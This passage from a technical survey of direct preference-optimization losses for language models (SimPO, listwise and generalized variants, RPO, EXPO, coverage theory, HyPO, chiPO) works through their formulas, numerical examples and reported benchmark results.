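Meng and colleagues chose this score because it approximates the quantity that guides a model when it generates text, whereas DPO's implicit reward depends on a reference model that plays no part in generation. The two scores can rank the same pair in opposite orders. Suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens and the dispreferred one has 100:

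| | Preferred, 20 tokens | Dispreferred, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Policy log-probability | −30 | −100 |
| Reference log-probability | −36 | −98 |
| DPO implicit reward, beta 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average log-probability per token | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| SimPO score, beta 2 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

DPO's margin is 0.8, so DPO treats the pair as correctly ordered and gives it a weight of 0.31. SimPO's margin is −1, so with a gamma of 1 it gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, and training pushes strongly to reverse the order. DPO's reward measures how much the policy has changed since training began, whereas SimPO's score depends only on the current policy.

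In CPO's preference term, the gap would be 70 in favor of the preferred response, almost entirely because that response is short. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 7 and the pair has almost no influence on training. If people had preferred the long response, the margin would be −7, and training would have to inflate the probabilities of long text to overcome it. Meng and colleagues give this as the reason for dividing by length.

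After DPO training, the policy gave the dispreferred response the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly. It is less clear whether this harms the output, because neither of the decoding methods Meng and colleagues used ranks whole responses by average log-probability. They used random sampling for AlpacaEval 2 and took the most probable token at each step for Arena-Hard.

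In SimPO, a pair whose score difference equals the target margin $\gamma$ still has a weight of 0.5, and training continues to widen the gap. IPO's loss, by contrast, rises again when the margin exceeds its target. The purpose of $\gamma$ is easier to see by comparison with DPO, which subtracts a different constant for each pair, computed from the reference model, while SimPO subtracts the same constant for every pair.

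SimPO divides beta by the response length, so its beta of 2 to 2.5 can't be compared directly with DPO's usual 0.1. For a 100-token response, a beta of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by only 0.02.

### The SimPO experiments

Meng and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two setups. In the "Base" setup they fine-tuned the pretrained model on 200,000 conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" setup they took the developer's finished chat model, sampled five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and had a small ranking model pick the best and the worst. Every method got one pass over the data. The scores, from 2024, are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 followed by win rates on Arena-Hard, in percent:

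| Starting model | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 14.7 / 7.0 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama 3 Base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 28.5 / 25.8 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, although the confidence intervals overlap on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 Instruct. ORPO beat DPO in only one of the eight. CPO scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard with Mistral Instruct (22.6%), but its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 50% longer, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

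The tuning was more careful than in most earlier work, with a separate learning-rate search for each method. It was still uneven, with twelve combinations of beta and gamma tried for SimPO and three values of beta for DPO. A later section covers independent tests of SimPO and ORPO.

Better preference labels helped about as much as a better loss. When Meng and colleagues relabeled the Llama 3 Instruct data with a stronger reward model, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, higher than SimPO's score on the old labels. SimPO rose to 53.7%. Both methods then had a raw win rate of 47.5%, so SimPO's remaining advantage came from shorter answers.

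The strongest SimPO model started from Gemma 2 9B, Google's open chat model. Training with DPO raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 67.8%, and training with SimPO raised it to 72.4%. The two methods were nearly level on Arena-Hard (58.9% for DPO and 59.1% for SimPO). On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous models, the SimPO version ranked 25th and the original Gemma 36th. This is evidence that the gain over the original model was not just a quirk of automated judges. It doesn't show that voters would have preferred SimPO to DPO, because the comparison there was with the original model.

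### Which part of SimPO does the work

Removing length normalization lowered the length-controlled win rate much more than removing the margin. On Mistral Base, Meng and colleagues found that the rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% without normalization and to 16.8% with the margin, gamma, set to zero. On Mistral Instruct, it fell from 32.1% to 19.1% and 30.9%, respectively. Models trained without normalization wrote long, repetitive text, although their AlpacaEval 2 answers were on average 26% longer in one setup and 6% shorter in the other.

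As SimPO's margin, gamma, increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but preferred responses became less likely on average. The win rate rose to a peak at an intermediate margin and then fell, so better ranking did not reliably mean better responses.

In an experiment added later, Meng and colleagues kept DPO's reference model but divided each log-ratio by the response's length. On Mistral Base, this raised DPO's score from 15.1% to 21.0%, nearly matching SimPO. SimPO's advantage in that setting therefore came mostly from correcting for length, in a dataset with a strong length bias, rather than from removing the reference model. On Mistral Instruct, where preferred and dispreferred responses had similar lengths, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%, and SimPO's lead there remains unexplained. Adding a fixed margin to DPO didn't help in either setting.

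### What holds the policy back

SimPO has neither a KL penalty nor a supervised term, so in principle its loss could fall while the model's writing collapses. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see it happen with proper tuning. They attribute the stability to small learning rates, varied preference data, and large models' general robustness to further training. They measured a fairly small divergence from the SFT model, but on held-out preferred responses rather than the policy's own output.

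After they released their Llama 3 models, users complained of losses in other abilities. Meng and colleagues then retrained Llama 3 8B Instruct at several learning rates. The table gives scores in percent, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
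| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ raised the chat benchmark score by nine points but lowered the arithmetic score by about twenty. With no reference model in the loss, the low learning rate had been keeping the model close to its starting point. Models differ in how high a rate they tolerate. Gemma 2 9B's scores on both tests barely changed at any rate tested, up to $10^{-6}$.

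A reference model is no guarantee against this kind of damage either. In the main experiments on Llama 3 Instruct, under a different test protocol, GSM8K accuracy fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO. ORPO, which has a supervised term, kept 64.6%. Adding such a term to SimPO on the relabeled data raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. (Supervised terms are also a remedy for falling likelihood of preferred responses.)

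### Entropy in place of a reference model

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, asked what objective a loss without a reference model corresponds to. The entropy $H(\pi)$ of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over responses. If there are $N$ possible responses and the reference model is uniform, the KL divergence from it is $\log N - H(\pi)$. The RLHF objective then becomes, apart from a constant,

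$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta H(\pi),$$

which is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and the same steps as in DPO's derivation lead to a logistic loss on beta times the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities.

That is CPO's preference term. They acknowledge that they add length normalization and the margin by hand to reach SimPO. Length normalization makes beta depend on a response's length, so the intractable term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels between responses of different lengths. The derivation therefore explains why a loss can do without a reference model, but it does not explain length normalization, the part of SimPO that matters most in the ablations.

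The objective is also strange if taken literally. There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. With a beta of 1, a single good response would need a reward about 1,080 higher than theirs to get half of the probability at the optimum. Offline training stays far from this optimum because it starts from a fluent model and stops after a short run.

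To see what happens when a policy does optimize the objective, Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models online to summarize Reddit posts. They rewarded each sampled summary with a reward-model score plus an entropy bonus, divided by length, and compared this with training under the usual KL penalty. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the KL runs were stable, but the entropy runs soon over-optimized. At $10^{-7}$, the 1-billion-parameter model improved steadily, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized at every setting they report and never beat its SFT starting point, even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was stable at $10^{-7}$.

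Their explanation is convincing. As a policy drifts away from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus is larger for responses to which the policy assigns low probability, so it can reward drift. Reversing the sign of the bonus stabilized the smallest model at $10^{-6}$, which fits this explanation, but did not stabilize the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd behavior of the middle size may be partly chance.

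They also trained the smallest model offline with SimPO itself. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits DPO, every run over-optimized, and larger margins made this worse. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, SimPO worked well. They suggest that offline, the reference model mostly supplies a margin, which a constant can replace. Their evidence is that during a DPO run, the reference model's average log-probability gap between the two responses stayed within a narrow range. But these were batch averages, which can hide large differences between pairs. The online experiments tested an entropy bonus with a separate reward model, not SimPO's loss on freshly sampled pairs, so they don't rule out an online version of SimPO.

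## Listwise losses and general families of preference losses

Most losses described so far compare two responses, but labelers often rank longer lists, as InstructGPT's did, to avoid rereading the prompt for every comparison. A developer can split such a ranking into pairs or train on the whole ranking at once.

### Plackett–Luce DPO

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. People pick the best response from the full list, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^r$. If $s_k$ is the implicit reward of the response ranked $k$th out of $K$, the loss is

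$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}\right].$$

The intractable term $\beta\log Z(x)$ would add the same constant to every score, so it cancels in each fraction. With two responses, the listwise loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the responses have implicit rewards of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55, as in the earlier example. The model picks A first with probability 0.665 and then B over C with probability 0.731, so the ranking has probability 0.486 and a loss of 0.72. At the start of training, when all three scores are zero, the probability is 1/6 and the loss is 1.79. The gradient at that point raises A's score with a weight of 0.67 and B's with 0.17, and lowers C's with 0.83. Three separate DPO pairs would raise A's score and lower C's with a weight of 1 each, and give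 B's no weight.

Rafailov and colleagues included this version in the DPO paper but did not test it. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduced PRO, which extends the pairwise comparison to several "one-to-N contrasts", each comparing one response with several others. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) show that PRO and Plackett–Luce DPO use the same ranking loss if both score responses by log-ratios.

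### LiPO: weighting pairs by label and position

Liu and colleagues treat preference training as learning to rank, the problem of ordering documents for a search query. They object that a loss based only on order ignores how much better one response is than another. If a labeling model gives three responses scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another three 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, Plackett–Luce DPO treats the two lists the same way.

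Their method, LiPO-λ, uses DPO's logistic loss on every pair in the list but multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi$ is a response's label, between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is its rank by the policy's current implicit rewards. The second factor is larger near the top of the list, so the loss penalizes confusing first place with second more than confusing second with third.

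With base-2 logarithms and a policy that already ranks the responses correctly, the weights for the first list are 0.21 for the top pair of responses, 0.05 for the bottom pair, and 0.49 for the pair of best and worst. The corresponding weights for the second list are 0.004, 0.001 and 0.010, so near-ties have almost no influence on training.

For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter SFT model, and an 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair to produce the labels. The table gives win rates against the SFT target text, in percent, first by that labeling model and then by a PaLM 2 judge:

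| Loss | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Each response scored alone (better of two losses) | 64.1 / 49.3 | 71.4 / 25.7 |
| Hinge loss on all pairs | 87.2 / 67.2 | 89.7 / 42.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5 / 67.1 | 91.1 / 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 88.3 / 67.1 | 90.6 / 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 / 68.3 | 92.6 / 47.9 |

Fitting the whole ranking worked no better than splitting it into pairs. Most methods improved when the list grew beyond two responses, probably mostly because a longer list supplies more text and more comparisons per prompt. Only LiPO-λ kept improving up to eight responses. With PaLM 2 as the judge, its advantage over DPO is clear on dialogue but within the margin of error on summaries. Evaluations by the labeling model are less informative because that model was also used to select the checkpoints.

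Human raters picked LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce DPO. On dialogue, they picked LiPO-λ 27% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. Only one test used rankings made by people, in lists of three from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons in that test and DPO won 25.5%, a difference of two or three answers across the 155 validation prompts.

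### Generalized preference optimization: changing the shape of the loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that fitting a reward model is binary classification, where the task is to predict which of two responses won. Statisticians have many loss functions for this problem, and each gives a direct preference method. The general loss (GPO) is $\mathbb{E}[g(m)]$, where $m$ is the winning response's implicit reward minus the losing response's, and $g$ is a convex function with a negative slope at zero. The negative slope makes training start by increasing $m$.

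The logistic function gives DPO. The squared function gives IPO, with beta equal to twice IPO's tau because the target margin here is 1 instead of 0.5. The hinge function gives a loss like SLiC-HF's, but with a reference model and no supervised term. A negative slope means that training widens the margin, and a positive slope means that training narrows it:

| Function $g(m)$ | Method | Slope at 0 | At 2 | At 5 | Effect on a pair with a margin above 1 |
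|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | DPO | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.007 | Widens it ever more slowly |
| Squared, $(m-1)^2$ | IPO | −2 | 2 | 8 | Pulls it back to 1 |
| Hinge, $\max(0,1-m)$ | SLiC type | −1 | 0 | 0 | Leaves it alone |
| Exponential, $e^{-m}$ | New | −1 | −0.14 | −0.007 | Widens it ever more slowly |
| Truncated squared, $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | New | −2 | 0 | 0 | Leaves it alone |
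| Savage, $1/(1+e^m)^2$ | New | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.0001 | Almost leaves it alone |

The functions differ even more on pairs in the wrong order. At a margin of −5, the slope is −148 for the exponential function, −0.99 for the logistic and −0.01 for Savage. One mislabeled pair could therefore dominate a batch under the exponential loss, while the Savage loss would nearly ignore it, much as KTO does. (Tang and colleagues list Savage among the convex losses, but it flattens out in both directions, so it isn't convex.)

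Near the start of training, every smooth function in the family behaves like a squared loss. The functions differ in how strongly a given beta restrains the policy, which depends on the ratio of the function's curvature at zero to its slope there. This ratio is 0.5 for the logistic function and 1 for the squared function, so DPO with a beta of 0.2 initially behaves like the squared loss with a beta of 0.1. In summarization experiments that used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges, the squared losses did best at a beta of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. Once Tang and colleagues allowed for this difference in beta, all six losses gave similar results. Quality rose at first as KL divergence increased, then fell as the policy over-optimized.

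### f-DPO: changing the divergence

GPO keeps the log-ratio as the score. That score comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, and a different penalty gives a different score. The usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, lets a policy concentrate on a few responses. To preserve more variety, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced it with the general form $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(u)]$, where $u = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and $f$ is convex. The reward then equals $\beta f'(u)$ plus a constant that cancels between two responses to the same prompt.

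| Divergence | Score $f'(u)$, without constants | Relative push on a response |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log u$ | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{u}{1+u}$ | $\frac{1}{1+u}$ |
| Forward KL | $-\frac{1}{u}$ | $\frac{1}{u}$ |

The theorem requires that the reference model give every response nonzero probability, and that $f'$ be invertible and undefined at $u = 0$. In all three rows, the score falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability. With penalties such as the chi-squared divergence, it can. The reward formula then has an extra term that varies by response and doesn't cancel.

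The last column follows from differentiating the score with respect to the response's log-probability. DPO pushes the two responses in a pair equally hard in opposite directions. Under forward KL, if the preferred response's probability has doubled and the dispreferred response's has halved, training pushes the dispreferred response down four times as hard as it pushes the preferred one up. Changing the divergence therefore changes how hard training pushes each response, as well as the ideal policy.

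Wang and colleagues report a trade-off between reward and variety across divergences. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) write in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that those results show reverse KL, which DPO uses, aligns best.

### Reward-aware preference optimization: fitting a measured gap

When a reward model has labeled the pairs, the trainer knows by how much one response is better. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which NVIDIA introduced in its 2024 work on Nemotron-4 340B, fits the implicit margin to that gap. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

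$$\mathbb{D}\Big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\;\Big\|\;\eta\big(r^\star(x,y_1)-r^\star(x,y_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $r^\star$ is the reward model, $\eta$ sets the scale of its scores, and $\mathbb{D}$ is either a squared distance or the KL divergence between the two preference probabilities that the margins imply.

With the KL version, the gradient's weight is $\sigma(\text{target gap}) - \sigma(\text{margin})$. At the start of training, a pair with a target gap of 0.2 has a weight of 0.05, and a pair with a target gap of 3 has a weight of 0.45. DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5. Once the margin exceeds the target gap, training reduces the margin. In this framework, DPO corresponds to an infinite target gap on every pair, conservative DPO to a constant finite gap, and IPO to a squared distance with a constant gap of 0.5.

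SimPO fits less closely. Sun and colleagues include it only with gamma set to zero and a "reference model" whose log-probability is proportional to length, which they admit isn't a valid probability distribution. Even then, their formula subtracts a multiple of the length from the response's log-probability, whereas SimPO divides the log-probability by the length.

RPO needs a good reward model, which makes it less simple than DPO, but it can still train on a fixed dataset. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) argues for a similar tradeoff. In its controlled experiments, the explicit preference model was a key reason repeated rounds of DPO outperformed a single offline run. The paper's method, DP3O, first trains such a model, then uses its predicted probabilities in place of hard labels, which reduces the variance of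 the loss.

### What a shared formula proves

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimizing any GPO loss is also the best policy, under the usual KL penalty, for a reward model fitted with the same function $g$. Each direct method therefore has a two-stage counterpart. DPO and IPO still differ because they fit different rewards. DPO's logistic function recovers the Bradley–Terry reward, while IPO's squared function recovers a response's average chance of winning.

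Sun and colleagues prove that the squared version of RPO has the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, if the policy generates several responses to each prompt and the trainer compares each response with the average of the others. The responses must come from the current policy, so the result doesn't apply to a fixed dataset.

A theorem about minimizers also assumes that training can reach them. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that DPO and RLHF can have different solutions when constraints such as early stopping, weight decay or limited network capacity restrict the policy. In a simulation with three responses, the two methods found the same policy without weight decay, but their policies differed more as weight decay increased. Every real training run has such constraints, so a shared ideal solution is weak evidence that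 two methods will produce equally good models.

### Two criticisms of the whole family

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* and its successor by Hu and colleagues make two criticisms that apply to DPO, IPO, GPO and f-DPO. The first is that these methods can't preserve a policy that is already good. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the reference model already writes A 60% of the time. DPO with a beta of 1 multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so the trained policy writes A 69% of the time. This happens because the loss depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it treats a policy that hasn't moved as having no preference. The papers prove that any loss in this family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor must also move it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is already ideal.

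The other criticism is that as beta approaches zero, DPO and IPO put all the probability on the single best response, even when people's preferences are mixed. Hu and colleagues would prefer that, in this limit, the policy generate each response in proportion to its support.

Their alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), has two versions. The compositional version, which the earlier paper called TYPO, adds two terms:

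$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is CPO's loss with a beta of 1, except that the supervised term uses the reference model's own samples instead of the preferred responses. The regression version defines $p_\theta = \pi_\theta(y_w)/(\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l))$, defines $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the same way, and minimizes

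$$\big(p_\theta - [\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\lambda)]\big)^2.$$

Averaged over many labels, the target is a weighted mean of the reference model's preference probability and people's. In the 60–40 example both are 0.6, so the policy does not change.

Whether DPO's behavior is a fault depends on what the policy is for. If 90% of people prefer one answer, a policy that matches their preferences still gives the less popular answer one time in ten. That makes sense for matters of taste but not for arithmetic. Like CPO, EXPO compares total log-probabilities, so response length affects it too. In EXPO's regression version, if the preferred response's log-probability starts 10 below that of the rejected response, $p_\theta$ is about 0.00005 and the gradient is almost zero, so training would hardly correct the ordering.

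The experiments moderately support EXPO. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with each method, and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 20.3% for the regression version of EXPO, 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. EXPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 14.6%, so EXPO's advantage over DPO appears only after correcting for length. On dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, EXPO's responses were somewhat more varied than DPO's and won more often, but Hu and colleagues tested only one value of beta for DPO and IPO.

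### The choices behind each method

The designer of one of these losses chooses how to score a response, what shape of loss to apply, how to weight pairs or what margin to aim for, and whether to add a supervised term. The score depends on the choice of divergence, and reverse KL gives the log-ratio.

| Method | Training example | Score | Shape | Target or weighting | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
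| DPO | Pair | Log-ratio | Logistic | None | No |
| Conservative, robust DPO | Pair | Log-ratio | Logistic in both directions | Assumed error rate | No |
| IPO | Pair | Log-ratio | Squared | Fixed target | No |
| KTO | One labeled response | Log-ratio | Sigmoid | Batch reference point, label weights | No |
| BCO | One labeled response | Log-ratio | Logistic | Midpoint of average rewards | No |
| SLiC-HF | Pair | Log-probability | Hinge | Fixed target | Yes |
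| RRHF | Pair or list | Average log-probability | Hinge | None | Yes |
| CPO | Pair | Log-probability | Logistic | None | Yes |
| ORPO | Pair | Log-odds | Logistic | None | Yes |
| SimPO | Pair | Average log-probability | Logistic | Fixed margin | No |
| Plackett–Luce DPO (and PRO as Liu and colleagues tested it) | Ranked list | Log-ratio | Softmax at each rank | None | No |
| LiPO-λ | List with graded labels | Log-ratio | Logistic | Label gap and position | No |
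| GPO | Pair | Log-ratio | Any suitable convex function | Depends on the function | No |
| f-DPO | Pair | $f'$ of the probability ratio | Logistic | None | No |
| RPO | Pair or list with rewards | Log-ratio | Squared or KL | Measured reward gap | No |
| DP3O | Pair with predicted probability | Policy-based | Soft labels | Predicted preference | Not part of the basic idea |
| EXPO, compositional (TYPO) | Pair plus reference samples | Log-probability | Logistic | None | On reference samples |
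| EXPO, regression | Pair | Log-probability | Squared, on probabilities | Mix of label and reference | No |

Developers can use most of these losses with either a fixed dataset or, as in online IPO, fresh samples. This choice affects how well the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty has the same gradient as a squared penalty on log-ratios averaged over responses sampled from the policy, whereas an offline loss applies its squared penalty to responses in the dataset. In their summarization runs, the offline penalty and the KL divergence rose together while the policy stayed near the reference model. With a small beta, the policy moved further away, and the offline penalty no longer tracked the KL divergence well.

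## Statistical theory: data coverage and misspecified policies

The lowest possible DPO loss doesn't rule out a policy that nearly always writes a response missing from the data, as the earlier three-response example illustrated. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a similar example. The reference model writes the first of three responses half the time, the second half the time, and the third never. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

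$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right).$$

Any policy with $b = 0$ and a positive $a$ has zero loss, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 fits the data as well as one with 1, 0 and 0. The third response's probability doesn't appear in the formula, and raising it by shrinking $a$ and $b$ by the same factor leaves $b/a$ unchanged.

RLHF rules this policy out, because the KL divergence is infinite when a policy generates something that the reference model never generates. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset, given exact optimization, also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't produce some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss.

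However, the example depends on the reference model never writing the third response. Suppose instead that it writes the third response once in a thousand times and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The reward model has no data on the third response either. If it scores the third response 0.84 above the first, and the second far below both, RLHF with a beta of 0.1 produces almost exactly the same bad policy. Whether RLHF is safer in practice therefore depends on how reward models score unfamiliar text and how well the KL penalty limits the damage.

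### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this precise with two definitions of coverage. Under global coverage, no policy the learner might consider is more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference model to write any response:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

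Local coverage requires such a limit, $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$. Global coverage is extremely demanding. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of at most $10^{-470}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$ if the learner can consider every policy.

Song and colleagues assume that the squared error of DPO's implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's responses, is at most a small number $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$. With global coverage, the policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is then at most of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$. Without global coverage, a policy can meet the same accuracy condition and still have an objective value of minus infinity.

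Their construction is less extreme than Xu and colleagues', because it requires neither unanimous preferences nor a badly wrong reward on the recorded responses. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, their true rewards differ by 1, and beta is 1. The ideal policy writes them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.1, the probabilities become 0.66 and 0.24. The difference between the rewards is still exactly right, but 10% of the policy's output now consists of other responses, which may be ones the reference model never writes. At a beta of 0.1, the same error would shift 63% of the probability to other responses.

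RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference model has zero KL penalty, and the optimal policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward over it. Since the optimal policy must do at least as well on the RLHF objective, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage within that distance is therefore enough, and the shortfall is at most of order $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the reward model's squared error on the reference model's responses.

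Much of the separation comes from the bound on rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also fails on their counterexample if rewards are unbounded. They argue that the two methods should be treated differently because developers routinely clip or normalize reward-model scores, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. That describes practice fairly, but it means RLHF's advantage comes partly from the clipping. They also show that DPO would get the same guarantee if a developer could first discard every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$.

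### A KL penalty estimated from fresh samples

Nobody can search through all policies and discard some, so Song and colleagues add a penalty instead. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

HyPO's DPO term uses the recorded pairs. To estimate the KL term, HyPO samples new responses from the policy during training and compares each one's log-probability under the policy and the reference model. The KL term lowers the probability of responses that have become much more likely than they were under the reference model, including ones that appear nowhere in the dataset. The samples need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model or value function, but unlike DPO it must generate text during training.

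On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence, 49 compared with 69. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. HyPO did worse than published PPO results on the summarization task. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage doesn't explain all the benefits of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

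### When similar responses supply the missing coverage

Counting ratios response by response makes coverage look hopeless, but a language model doesn't learn about each response separately. Suppose a model's reward estimate must follow a straight line, so that the second of three responses always scores halfway between the other two. Data comparing only the first and second, with a true difference of 1 in favor of the second, then implies that the unseen third is better by another 1. With a uniform reference model and a beta of 1, the policy writes the three with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both recorded responses have become less likely, and correctly so. (Song and colleagues' printed version of this example gives the third response the lowest reward, which contradicts their conclusion, so the numbers here reverse it.)

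They simulated a larger case with 100 responses described by 16 features, and preference data on only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data. When they removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of quality. Coverage for a language model therefore depends on whether the dataset contains the right kinds of differences between responses, which is much harder to measure than a probability ratio.

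### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Even local coverage may be a poor guarantee, because the probability ratio between a policy and the reference model can be very large for some responses even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a policy writes a certain response one time in ten, and the reference model is 22,000 times less likely to write it. If the other responses keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is only about 0.9.

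Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure the mismatch with a different quantity, the policy's average probability ratio:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

$C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference model and equals the chi-squared divergence apart from a constant and a scale factor. If a reward estimate's typical error is $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, it can grow to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ on the policy's. In the example, $C^\pi$ is about 2,200, so the error can grow 47-fold while the KL divergence stays below 1. A KL penalty rises with the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, while the possible error rises with the ratio's square root, so optimization can find responses whose overestimated reward more than offsets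 the penalty.

The remedy is to penalize the chi-squared divergence as well. Huang and colleagues call the resulting method χPO. With $z = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it replaces DPO's score $\beta \log z$ with

$$\beta\,(z + \log z),$$

and clips the difference between the two scores before applying DPO's logistic loss. The $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from the KL penalty, which χPO keeps because f-DPO's reward formula fails for a chi-squared penalty alone.

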